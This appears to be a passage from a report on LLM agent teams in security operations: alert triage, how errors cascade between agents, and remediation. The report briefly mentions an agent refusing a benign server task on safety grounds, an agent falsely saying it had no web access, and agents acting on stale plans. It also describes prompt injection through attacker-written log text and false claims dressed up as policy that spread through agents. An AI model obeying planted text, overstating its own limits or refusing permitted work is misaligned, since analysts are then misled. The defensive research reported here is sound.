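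### Effort before closing an alert

Wrongly dismissing an alert does more harm than wrongly escalating one, so an agent should search more thoroughly before it dismisses an alert. The five approaches did not do so consistently. They averaged between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation. Four of the five also averaged fewer successful searches before dismissals than before escalations. Chain-of-Verification, for instance, averaged 1.68 before dismissals and 2.55 before escalations.

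The gap in successful searches is partly another measure of the empty-search problem, because agents that found nothing tended to dismiss the alert. The total number of searches is more informative, because an agent can always search again after an empty result, though none of the five approaches required this.

### AIDA's four roles

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), a system with a proposer, a challenger and a judge. The proposer, called the Strategist, chooses up to five searches and must then state a thesis based on what it has found. The thesis is a written verdict with the evidence for it and a confidence score.

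The Executor, an ordinary program with no language model, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed to run. In the case of the backup account, if the change register is offline, a careless summary might read "no approved change found", but the Executor would record that the search failed.

The Adversary, a reviewer agent, receives the thesis and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the Strategist's mistakes. It can point to evidence that contradicts the thesis or name missing evidence that might change it, but it cannot run searches. The Judge then weighs the thesis and the Adversary's challenge against the evidence, and either gives the verdict or orders another round of searches, with a limit of three rounds.

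The system records all of this in an append-only ledger, where it can add entries but never change or remove them. If the Strategist first blames a thief and later a backup job, the ledger keeps both theses and the evidence that led from one to the other.

AIDA also sets a stricter test for dismissal. The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert, and it needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or a sufficiently complete investigation to dismiss one. The Judge's actual instructions are looser, because they also allow a dismissal when the alert itself shows no sign of attack tools, scanning or anomalous behaviour.

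On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, a false-negative rate of 3.1%. It also escalated 12 harmless alerts, so its investigation load was (218 + 12) / 1,247 = 18.4%, close to the ideal 18.0%. Its F1 score was 0.958, compared with 0.744 for Direct-Prompt. In triage, F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks:

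*F1 = 2 × attacks caught / (2 × attacks caught + false alarms + missed attacks)*

AIDA searched more before dismissing an alert (4.79 searches on average) than before escalating one (2.27). Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, compared with under 2 cents for Direct-Prompt.

### What the extra agents add

The reviewers reduced false alarms from 43 to 12 but did not produce the drop in missed attacks. Across the 1,247 alerts, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. The Judge never requested a second round. The Strategist's own verdicts therefore missed the same seven attack alerts as the full system. Fewer false alarms save analysts time, but a false alarm is a less serious error than a missed attack.

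Tsegai and colleagues also tested removing roles one at a time, using a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The figures for missed attacks in this table, and some of those for false alarms, are calculated from the published scores.

| Roles | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary; the Adversary decides | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
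| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| Strategist, Adversary and Judge | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The full system used more than five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the Strategist alone. It raised four fewer false alarms and missed the same number of attacks. The difference in F1 was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.093. The Adversary's contribution was even less certain, since the full system scored only 0.006 higher than the Strategist and Judge without it.

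Removing the Judge lowered F1 from 0.952 to 0.895, and the interval for the difference, 0.008 to 0.131, excludes zero. However, this version also gave the final decision to the Adversary, the agent whose job is to find faults. The result is a good argument against letting a critic make the final decision, but weaker evidence that every system needs a judge, because the Strategist did slightly better with no reviewer than with the critic deciding.

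The improvement most likely comes from the Strategist's instructions. According to them, a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, finding no related events does not make an alert harmless, and the model should try other terms and time windows when a search finds little. The Strategist alone used only about a third more tokens than Direct-Prompt. It missed 7% of the attack alerts in the subset, while Direct-Prompt missed 40% in the full sample. The Executor and the larger search budget may have helped too. Running Direct-Prompt with the Strategist's instructions would help separate these effects, but that experiment is missing.

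Other studies also give limited support for extra agents at this stage. In experiments, *CORTEX* (2025), an earlier system that divides triage among specialists, produced substantially fewer false positives than single agents, which fits the pattern in AIDA. *WARDEN*, a master's thesis by Zane, tested a system with a challenger on 60 alerts from a working SOC in 2026. The challenger reviewed 35 verdicts and changed none, though it adjusted the confidence score in four cases.

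*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on simulated attacks hidden among a healthcare company's records. With each of four models, a team of agents made up of a coordinator and specialists found a smaller share of the attack events than a single agent did. With Claude Opus 4.7, the team found 71% and the single agent 75%. With Gemini Pro, the team found 64% and the single agent 78%. However, the team's reports named more of the attacker's addresses and domains. Every case contained an attack, so the study cannot show how often the agents would have closed a case by mistake.

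### How far the results reach

ALERT-BENCH covers a narrow range of attacks. Two detection rules for failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither rule fired on anything harmless, so the sample mainly tests whether an agent escalates web scanning. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed all the others would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.989, higher than AIDA's. However, nobody could have chosen those rules without knowing which alerts were attacks, and on a real company's website most failed requests are harmless.

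Only five attack alerts came from anything other than web scanning. Three came from scans for network services and two from an attacker gaining administrator rights. AIDA and Direct-Prompt each caught one of the five. This is too small a sample to compare the systems, but it provides no evidence that AIDA's advantage extends beyond web scanning.

Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on a second set of recordings with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It missed one of about 20 attack alerts and reached an F1 score of 0.927. With so few attack alerts, the true false-negative rate could plausibly be from 1% to 24%. Both sets of recordings also came from the same family of datasets, so the results don't show how AIDA would handle another organisation's logs.

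AIDA's performance depended heavily on the model. On the 300-alert subset, it scored 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, but 0.717 with the larger GPT-OSS 120B and 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma4 31B it caught every attack, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and more recent models might miss far fewer attacks even with the simplest approach. The study doesn't include the leading models of late 2026.

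Attacks are also much rarer in most SOCs than in this sample. AIDA escalated 1.2% of the harmless alerts. At that rate, a SOC with 10,000 alerts and ten real attacks a day would get about 117 false alarms daily.

### Closing the backup-account alert

One of AIDA's successes shows why the backup account is a harder case. An employee's mail account had logged in seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist suspected an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that the records showed no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that mail programs often reconnect. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

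The same argument could lead an agent to dismiss logins by a thief who had the backup password. With the right password, the thief would have succeeded at all 40 logins, and could have made them all from an internal address if already inside the network. The alert contains no attack tool or scan, so a Judge that found nothing anomalous in the logins could close it under the looser part of its instructions.

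Newer models also struggle to detect attacks that use valid credentials. In the main tests by Amouyal and colleagues, agents using GPT-5.5 found 89% to 97% of attack events on average, but only 50% to 66% when an employee who was about to leave downloaded large numbers of files. Every action in that scenario used legitimate access, so the agent had to notice that the number of downloads was unusual for that employee.

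An agent should therefore close the backup alert only if it finds a harmless explanation that fits the details. The possible evidence varies widely in value:

| What the agent finds | How far it supports closing the alert |
|---|---|
| No failed logins | Hardly at all, since a thief with the right password would not fail |
| No match for the source address in lists of known attackers | Hardly at all if the address is internal |
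| Logins from the usual backup server | Somewhat, though an intruder could control that server |
| An approved change that names this account, these servers and this night | Strongly, if the agent reads it from the register itself |
| Activity on the servers that matches the backup program's normal behaviour | Strongly, together with the approved change |

The agents in ALERT-BENCH could not have made this decision well, because they had no access to change records. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving agents more search tools, covering change records, account roles and planned maintenance.

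Before an agent relies on an empty result, it can check that the search works. If a query for the backup account's logins finds nothing from last night, when the normal backup ran, the query is wrong or the logs are missing. This check takes one more search and would expose many errors caused by a bad time window or a misspelled name.

Zane gave the agent a third verdict, "needs human review", for investigations that find too little evidence for either of the other two. The agent chose it for 32 of the 60 alerts and judged another eight to be real attacks, so two-thirds of the alerts still went to a person. A filter for known harmless patterns closed nine others in about a tenth of a second each, without using a model. Zane had no independent record of which alerts were attacks, so the thesis cannot include a false-negative rate.

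If no change record explains the backup account's logins, the agent should escalate the alert with a note of what it searched, what it found and which searches failed. A missing record would not prove theft, because administrators sometimes forget to file one.

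## How an error passes from one agent to the next

Suppose the triage agent escalates the backup alert and writes that someone has probably stolen the password, but that the change register was offline and it has not identified the machine behind the logins. The planning agent shortens this for the approver to "Stolen backup password. Disable the account." The approver sees that one agent reported a theft and another based a plan on that report, and records "theft confirmed, plan approved".

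A cascading error is a mistake by one agent that later agents accept and build on. In this example, the planner shortened a sentence, and the approver counted the planner's message as a second piece of evidence, although it only repeated the first. "Probably stolen" became "confirmed stolen" in two handoffs, without any agent inventing anything. If the logins came from a new backup job, payments will stop.

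### Wrong facts, unsupported claims and lost qualifications

Different mistakes in a handoff need different checks:

| Error | In the backup case | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | "The logins came from outside the network", when they came from the backup server | The login records |
| Unsupported claim | "There is no approved change", when the register was offline | A list of the searches the agent made and their results |
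| Lost qualification | "Probably stolen" becomes "stolen" | The triage agent's original note |

An unsupported claim can turn out to be true. If an agent guesses that no change was approved and is right, a later check of the register will not reveal that it was guessing. Treating an empty search as proof of innocence is the same mistake.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish factuality errors, which are claims that contradict the facts, from faithfulness errors, which are claims that the agent's evidence does not support. By these definitions, a lost qualification is a faithfulness error, because the triage note does not support "confirmed". This error is easy to miss because the account, the servers and the times are all still correct, and each agent can point to the message before its own.

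In 2025, Cemri, Pan and colleagues published a broader classification, which sorts the failures of agent teams into 14 types based on 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks (software packages for building such teams). The types fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the result. The planner dropping the doubt is an example of misalignment, and the approver not looking at the evidence is an example of failed verification.

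The runs labeled as misalignment involve a very mixed set of problems. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched 242 runs with that label for clear cases of an agent acting without regard to what another agent knew or needed, and found 39. In one, a supervising agent kept supplying account passwords to an agent that needed an access token. Many of the other runs had problems with tools or message formats, which better handoffs might not fix.

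### A model of how errors spread

Xie and colleagues model an error as something like an infection that spreads through messages. An agent has adopted the error if its output states the false claim or depends on it. If the false claim is that a theft occurred, a planner that writes only "disable the account" has adopted it, because the plan makes no sense without the theft.

The model uses these quantities:

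- *aᵢⱼ* is 1 if agent *i* reads the output of agent *j*, and 0 if it does not. The matrix *A* contains all these values, so it describes who reads whom.
- *sᵢ(t)* is the probability that agent *i* holds the error in round *t*.
- *β* is the pass rate, the probability that one agent holding the error gets a reader to adopt it in one round.
- *δ* is the correction rate, the probability that an agent holding the error drops it in one round, whether through checking, self-correction or forgetting.

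The probability for the next round is

*sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × fᵢ(t)*

The first part covers agents that already hold the error and keep it. The second covers agents that do not hold it yet, and *fᵢ(t)* is the chance that at least one of the agents they read passes it on:

*fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β × aᵢⱼ × sⱼ(t))*

If *β* is 0.42, an agent that reads one colleague who holds the error adopts it with probability 0.42. If the agent reads two such colleagues, the probability rises to 1 − 0.58², or 0.66. The approver in the backup case faced this higher probability if it read both the triage report and the plan.

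While few agents hold the error, the equations simplify, and the error grows if

*βρ(A) > δ*

Here *ρ(A)* is the spectral radius of the matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It measures how fast the number of routes through the team multiplies each round. With a coordinator and three specialists that report back to it, a message can leave the coordinator and return by three routes in two rounds, so *ρ(A)* is √3, about 1.73.

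For a team of this shape built with the LangGraph framework, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.42 and *δ* at 0.08. The left side of the condition is 0.42 × 1.73 = 0.73, far above 0.08, so the error grows. To stop the growth without rewiring the team, an engineer would have to lower the pass rate below 0.08 / 1.73, or about 0.05.

The condition does not work for a strictly one-way chain. If the triage agent writes to the planner, the planner writes to the approver and no agent writes back, no route returns to its start. *ρ(A)* is then zero, so the condition predicts no growth at any pass rate, yet the error can still reach the last agent. If each agent reads one handoff once, the probability of this is the product of the pass rates. Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.92 for a chain of five agents. At that rate, an error by the triage agent would reach the approver with probability 0.92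 × 0.92 ≈ 0.85. Checks that halved the pass rate at both handoffs would reduce this to 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.21.

The 0.92 estimate is probably too high for real mistakes. The researchers measured how often agents repeated a random codeword instead of a false claim, and agents have no reason to object to a meaningless codeword. They also fitted two parameters to only four data points for each team shape, so a close fit is unsurprising. Xie and colleagues present the growth condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not as a calibrated prediction.

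The model also treats an error as either present or absent, so it cannot represent an error in which the claim stays the same but its stated certainty changes from "probably" to "confirmed".

### Spread through six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then planted a false claim in teams of three or four agents, built with six frameworks. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five frameworks every agent eventually adopted it, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% did on average. The teams included agents with reviewer or quality-assurance roles, so the role alone did not stop the error. One of the five frameworks, MetaGPT, has a workflow that runs in one direction, the case the growth condition does not cover.

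In LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks with a coordinator, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error that the researchers planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while the spread from a worker was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Workers communicate mainly through the coordinator, so if it ignores a worker's claim, the claim goes no further. Slack's Director is similarly central because every Expert reads its journal, and an early wrong note there could do more harm than a wrong answer from one Expert.

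Late correction also left more to clean up. On average, the agents had produced 1.0 round of contaminated work when the researchers intervened at step 2, 2.9 rounds at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. These counts cover work produced before the correction, so they are bound to increase with delay. Xie and colleagues read the increase as growing resistance to correction, but it doesn't show that late corrections fail more often. It does illustrate why correcting "confirmed stolen" takes less work before the planner has written a plan around it.

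The main limit of the spread results is that the researchers wrote the claim into the instructions of the agent that starts the work. Models are trained to follow their instructions, so an agent that repeats such a claim is doing as it was told and has little reason to doubt the source. An ordinary mistake starts as the agent's own reading of some evidence, and the agent is often unsure of it, so the 100% figures are weak evidence of how often such a mistake would spread.

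In a second experiment, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and measured how often it reached the final output. When the claim was plainly worded, the rate was near zero in almost every combination of framework and task, though the highest was 46.7%. Presenting the claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix raised the rate to between 77% and 100% in five of the frameworks, and to between 32% and 52% in CrewAI.

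These results matter for a SOC because its routine messages, such as "Per policy, disable the account" and "urgent: active credential theft", often resemble the ones that succeeded. An agent that has learned to defer to such messages will also defer to them when they are wrong.

### Errors that fade

In other experiments, agents often corrected one another. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models answer in turn on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with each model reading the earlier answers. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 in the first answer to 0.272 in the last. When the researchers followed individual claims from one answer to the next, the later model corrected or weakened 54.6% of them and made 7.3% worse.

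Part of that fall comes from the choice of models. The published averages show that in the main experiment GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer and Llama 3 70B, which had the lower score, always wrote the third. A separate test gives a fairer comparison because it varied the order. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first and 0.326 to 0.338 when it wrote last. The score still improved, but by little more than half the headline figure.

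But factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three answers, partly because the later models deleted some correct claims or introduced errors into them. In a handoff, the deleted detail could be the one that mattered, such as the name of the server behind the logins.

A team of agents can absorb one member's error if the others have sound evidence, but it does much worse when they have all read the same false statement. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six team designs on questions that require facts from several documents. Giving one agent a false fact lowered the team's accuracy by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while putting the false fact in the input that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

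Errors are common even when agents reach the right answer. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 agent debates that ended in a wrong answer and 500 that ended in a right one. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in both groups. The groups differed in recovery, with agents failing to act on a correction or a better answer in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones.

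Access to evidence helped more than any change to the team. On two sets of questions that require several documents, letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference. When most agents started with the wrong answer, the group recovered only about a third of the time. These were fairly small open-weight models, and newer ones may recover more often.

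The two sets of findings are compatible. Models can correct a false statement about photosynthesis because they learned about it in training, but they have no such knowledge of whether an administrator approved a backup job last night, and agents can't work that out by talking to one another.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) states mathematically that an agent can be certain of choosing a valid action only if some action is valid in every situation that fits what it has seen. In Heng's experiment, several teams changed and reversed a shared setting, and a model had to name its current value. When the last event was hidden, three histories fitted the record equally well. More reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes produced 12 to 17 correct answers out of 40, no better than chance. Adding one sentence that described the hidden event raised the score to 40.

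The backup alert also fits two situations that call for opposite decisions, but checking the change register is right in both. The planner will only think to do this if the handoff includes the fact that nobody has checked yet.

### What a handoff should carry

A handoff needs at least four things for the next agent to judge a claim and not merely repeat it:

| Item | In the backup case |
|---|---|
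| The claim, in its original strength | "Someone has probably stolen the backup account's password" |
| A link to the raw evidence | The saved SIEM query and the 40 login records it returned |
| Confidence, with the reason for it | "Moderate: the speed is unusual, but backup software can also work this fast" |
| What the agent did not check | "Change register offline. Source machine not identified" |

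Agents rarely follow links to check each other's claims. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,500 runs with recent models from several companies and found no case in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. One agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after reading only the quotations that a colleague had sent. Where checking did happen, a fixed step in the workflow enforced it.

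In that study the agents worked for different people or organisations and could not see one another's files. Agents in one SOC work for the same employer and can often query the same logs, so checking should be easier for them. They still may not check unprompted, so it is safer for the program that runs the workflow to open the link itself and show the approver the login records.

The confidence entry deserves the least trust. Pitre and colleagues found that agents grew more confident during a debate even when their answers were wrong, and they advise against using confidence alone to decide which agent to believe. AIDA's Strategist was also highly confident when it mistook a mail program's logins for an attack. An agent's reason for its confidence is more useful, because another agent can compare it with the evidence.

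The list of unchecked items should separate searches that failed from searches that found nothing, as AIDA's Executor does, and name the searches that no agent tried. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe final reports that listed documents as "not provided" when another agent had them and nobody had asked for them. In another run, an agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a command. When other agents accept a statement like that, they stop trying too. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend dedicated message fields for a claim's origin and an agent's capabilities, so that these details don't depend on how an agent words its summary. They did not test whether such fields reduce errors.

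A checker has to compare the last message with the triage agent's original note, as well as each message with the one before it. Otherwise, "probably stolen" could become "apparently stolen", then "stolen", then "confirmed stolen", and the checker might accept each small change. Heng found a related problem when agents that each saw part of the data merged several vocabularies. In nine of 40 merges, two different terms were treated as the same. Checks between pairs of vocabularies detected none of these errors, but a check across the whole set removed all nine.

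### Tracking where each claim came from

Xie and colleagues built a program that automates some of this work. It intercepts every message between agents, splits it into single claims, and compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. A claim that follows from the record goes through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence. It treats all other claims as uncertain, and the operator chooses how many of them to verify.

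The researchers tested the program on three frameworks, against plainly worded false claims and ones presented as policy or as a security emergency. The averages were:

| Method | Final output free of the error | Output also usable | Tokens per usable, error-free output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| A guard checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
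| Claim tracking, uncertain claims labelled but not verified | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim tracking, uncertain claims from central agents verified | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim tracking, all uncertain claims verified | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Most of the gain came from the form of tracking that used the fewest tokens, which labels uncertain claims when passing them on and keeps them out of the confirmed record. Verifying every uncertain claim added five percentage points and nearly tripled the number of tokens used. The guard that checked whole messages kept many errors out, but it usually left the team without a usable result, which in incident response would mean an alert with no decision.

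Detection had almost no effect without blocking. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the blocking, so that the next agent was free to ignore the warning, only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection.

Some results were weaker than the averages. In LangGraph, against false security emergencies, each form of tracking kept the error out of only 76.7% of runs. The least resource-intensive form slowed the spread there, cutting the estimated rate at which agents passed on the error from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents holding it at the end from 80% to 18%. But the estimated correction rate was zero, so by the researchers' condition the error was still growing when the runs stopped, and a long incident would give it more time to spread.

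The larger problem for a SOC is finding confirmed facts to check claims against. The researchers used a knowledge base they had built. A new incident has no such knowledge base, so nobody can look up whether the backup password was stolen. The program could check parts of the claim against the login records and the change register, if both were available. It could also keep "stolen" labelled as unverified through both handoffs, which would have been enough to warn the approver.

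A record of origins also helps engineers work out afterwards which agent went wrong. The agent whose output changed most may only have reacted to a bad message. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function at a time and tried to identify that agent from the team's behaviour. Picking the agent with the largest change succeeded in 43% of cases. Subtracting the change each agent inherited from the agents before it raised this to 77%.

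### When the attacker writes part of the evidence

Errors can start in the logs as well as with an agent. Logs often include text chosen by the person who caused the event. Anyone who tries to log in can type any username, and the system may record it. The same goes for the web address in a request, the name of an uploaded file and the subject line of an email. An intruder who already controls a server can also choose the names of programs and scheduled tasks.

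Text in a log entry can mislead an agent by giving it an instruction, such as a request to close the alert. A language model receives its instructions and the log entries as one stream of text, so it may obey a sentence it should only have read as evidence. This is known as prompt injection. The text can also mislead the agent with a false statement, which is harder to filter out because it looks like any other entry.

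Suppose the thief creates a scheduled task on one of the 40 servers and names it "Approved backup migration". The triage agent finds it and accurately reports that the server has a scheduled task with that name. The planner shortens this to "activity matches an approved backup migration". The thief's label has now become a finding by the security team, and an agent that reads only the planner's message cannot tell where it came from.

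Several agents reading the same log entry do not provide independent checks on it. Yu and colleagues measured the larger losses in this situation, when every agent's input contained the same false statement. However, they put their false statements in question-answering material, and Xie and colleagues inserted theirs as messages, so neither experiment measured how well false statements planted in security logs would mislead agents. Claims presented as company policy were successful, which suggests that an attacker would benefit from imitating official language.

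Elastic withholds tools from its Pattern Finder, the agent that reads the logs, but a false statement can still reach later agents through that agent's summary. To prevent this, the handoff must mark which words came from a field that outsiders can write to, and later agents must not be able to remove the mark. The agents should also draw on different sources where they can. An intruder who controls a backup server can write almost anything in that server's logs, but usually cannot add an entry to the change register, so the planner should look for the approval there.

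## Remediation: from a diagnosis to a change in live systems

Suppose the planner checks the change register, finds no approved backup job, and traces the logins to an employee's laptop that a thief controls. The diagnosis is now correct, but it doesn't determine what to do about the backup account. Disabling the account, the obvious response, would stop the payment process.

### From a diagnosis to a command

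The planning agent first has to decide what should be true when the work ends. Here, the thief should have no access and no way back in, and payments and backups should still run. The agent then has to find everything that depends on the account. The alert doesn't list these dependencies, so the agent must search the logs for programs that use the account and look up who owns them.

It can choose commands only after that. On many systems, disabling an account blocks new logins but leaves open sessions running, so the thief could keep working on all 40 servers unless the plan includes another command to end those sessions. The order of the commands also matters. Moving payments to a new account before disabling the old one keeps payments running but gives the thief more time. A compromise might be to block the old account everywhere except on the payment server until the move is complete.

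After running the commands, the agent should check whether the thief still has access and whether a payment goes through. An agent that checks only the account's status will see "disabled" and report success, even if the problem remains.

Suppose the planner skips the dependencies and an agent disables the account at 02:15. The diagnosis is right and the command works as intended, but payments stop and the thief can still get back in through a scheduled task they created under another account.

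### What agents leave out of their plans

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents plan this kind of work. They attacked ten cloud servers, eight running Linux and two running Windows, and saved a copy of each disk. An agent received the copy along with alerts and scan results from a security product, and had to report what had happened and write a remediation plan. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions set off alerts, so the agent had to find the rest on the disk. The researchers tested 23 models, each working as a single agent.

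No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten servers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest averages, 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, but these cover only nine servers because it refused on safety grounds to work on the tenth, which held a self-spreading program. Averaging the published scores of all 23 models gives 68% for detection and 47% for planning. On one server, which the attacker had entered through a well-known flaw in the Log4j software, GPT-5.5 scored 96.5% for detection but 33.3% for planning.

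| Part of the work | What agents usually did well | What they often missed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the attack | Malicious programs and files linked to an alert | Hidden ways back in, such as altered login scripts |
| Removing it | Stopping a malicious program and deleting its file | Changing leaked passwords and blocking outbound connections |
| Closing weaknesses | Standard fixes, such as updating vulnerable software | Weaknesses that no alert or scan had pointed to |
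| Checking the result | Very little | Whether the fix worked and normal services still ran |

Some of the omissions resemble the backup case. On one server, the agents almost never planned to check that the company's own application had survived the clean-up. On another, the attacker had guessed a help-desk password, and only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed fixing both the password and the badly protected service behind the attack. Agents still did far better than a conventional disk scanner, which scored 2.1% for finding the attacker's ways back in.

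In the planning scores, each item carried one point for a correct fix and one for completeness, which included verification and side effects. A plan with every correct fix and no verification would therefore score about 50%. But the agents' instructions called for a prioritised plan and did not mention verification, so some agents may have lost points for omitting it.

In a further experiment that supports this reading, Wang and colleagues gave some models general procedures and report templates from a working incident response team. GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection score on another server fell by 12 percentage points, perhaps because it stopped looking once it had covered the listed categories. Even so, a written procedure takes little effort to add, and a SOC should try one before adding more agents.

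Three language models graded the plans, and their scores closely matched a security expert's on a sample (correlation 0.96). Nobody ran the plans on a live server, so the scores don't measure how often a command would have failed or stopped a service. The tests also don't cover the problems that arise when several agents act at once.

### Several agents acting on the same systems

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many apparent communication failures between agents are problems that database engineers have studied for decades. One is the lost update. Suppose two agents read the same list of firewall rules. The first adds a rule that blocks the thief's address and saves the list. The second adds a rule for the new payment account and saves its own copy, which erases the block without giving either agent an error message.

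*S-Bus* (2026) reports a small test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time and silently overwrote one another's work in all 20 trials. The researchers set up the collision, so the result shows that nothing prevented the overwriting, but not how often it would happen in practice.

Agents can also interfere with each other without changing the same thing. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case recorded on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs applications. A faulty update had left three services on the wrong software version, and a remediation agent listed them for repair. Before it repaired them, a second agent was preparing a trial copy of one service for the next release. It read the faulty version number and built the copy from it. The remediation agent then fixed the three services on its list, which did not include the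 copy.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version. The remediation agent saw the copy in its final check but judged it outside its task. The copy would not have set off an alarm until it began to receive customers' traffic. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version. The agents already followed the common precaution of giving each agent its own objects to change, but this did not prevent the fault, which came from what they read.

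Across ten tasks that the researchers chose because the agents would collide, uncoordinated agents produced a correct result in only 13% of trials.

### Plans that go out of date

The second agent in the Kubernetes case acted on information that was correct when the agent read it but wrong a few seconds later. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how it arises when agents check something in one step and act on it in a later one, assuming nothing has changed in between. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, places only two papers in this category.

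Language models make the gap longer. As Yang and colleagues point out, a model may think for seconds or minutes, while the action itself takes milliseconds. A simple calculation shows the effect. If changes to a system arrive at random, on average once every *m* minutes, the chance of at least one change during a gap of *T* minutes is

*P = 1 − e^(−T/m)*

If a system changes once an hour on average, a plan that takes ten minutes to write and approve has a 15% chance of being out of date. If the agent checks again one second before acting, the chance falls to about 0.03%. The real risk is probably higher during an incident, when people and agents are making many changes at once.

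An agent with a different goal can undo a fix. Suppose one agent disables the backup account. Another, whose task is to keep backups running, sees that tonight's job has failed, finds the disabled account and enables it again. Both agents have followed their instructions, but the thief can log in. A message explaining why the account must stay disabled helps only if it arrives before the second agent acts.

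Agents may also respond to a failed fix with more fixes, though the evidence here is practitioners' warnings rather than measurements. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can build further actions on its first mistake. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects a serious incident in which agents make a complicated fault worse before any person joins, and responders then have to contend with agents that keep acting.

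Remediation can also destroy evidence. If one agent restarts a server to remove the thief's program while another is still investigating, the restart erases the server's memory, which may have held the only trace of where the thief went next. Wang and colleagues told their agents to recommend backing up or quarantining files instead of deleting them, and the agents had only a read-only copy, so they could not damage anything. On a live server, the workflow has to make the remediation agent wait until the investigator has collected the evidence. Disconnecting the server from the network while leaving it running can contain the thief in the meantime.

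### A stale check in Amazon's own automation

Ordinary programs can act on stale plans too. Late on 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost access to the database service DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region for almost three hours. Other services there had problems until the next afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which doesn't mention any AI agent, traces the outage to two copies of a program that interfered with each other.

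The programs managed DNS records, which tell computers the network address behind a name. A program called the Planner regularly wrote new plans that listed the addresses for DynamoDB. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put these plans into effect. Before an Enactor started on a plan, it checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. On the night of the outage:

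1. One Enactor made this check, started work and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the newest.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the newest plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because it was so far out of date, which removed every address from the record.

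AWS confirms that the first Enactor's check was stale by the time it applied the plan. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the records by hand.

AWS already ran each update as a transaction, an operation that either completes fully or has no effect, so two Enactors working at the same time could not leave a record with a mixture of their plans. However, an old plan could still replace a new one. Comparing the plans' ages inside the transaction would have caught the error. AWS turned off both programs worldwide until it could fix the flaw and add further protections.

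The backup case could go wrong in the same way. An approver might confirm at 02:20 that payments have moved to the new account. If the move fails at 02:25 and payments return to the old account, an agent that disables the old account at 02:30 will stop them, even though the check was correct at 02:20.

### Two cases of damage by a single agent

The two best-documented cases of AI agents damaging production systems each involved a single agent that was not responding to an attack. They show what an agent with excessive access can do, but not whether a second agent would have stopped it.

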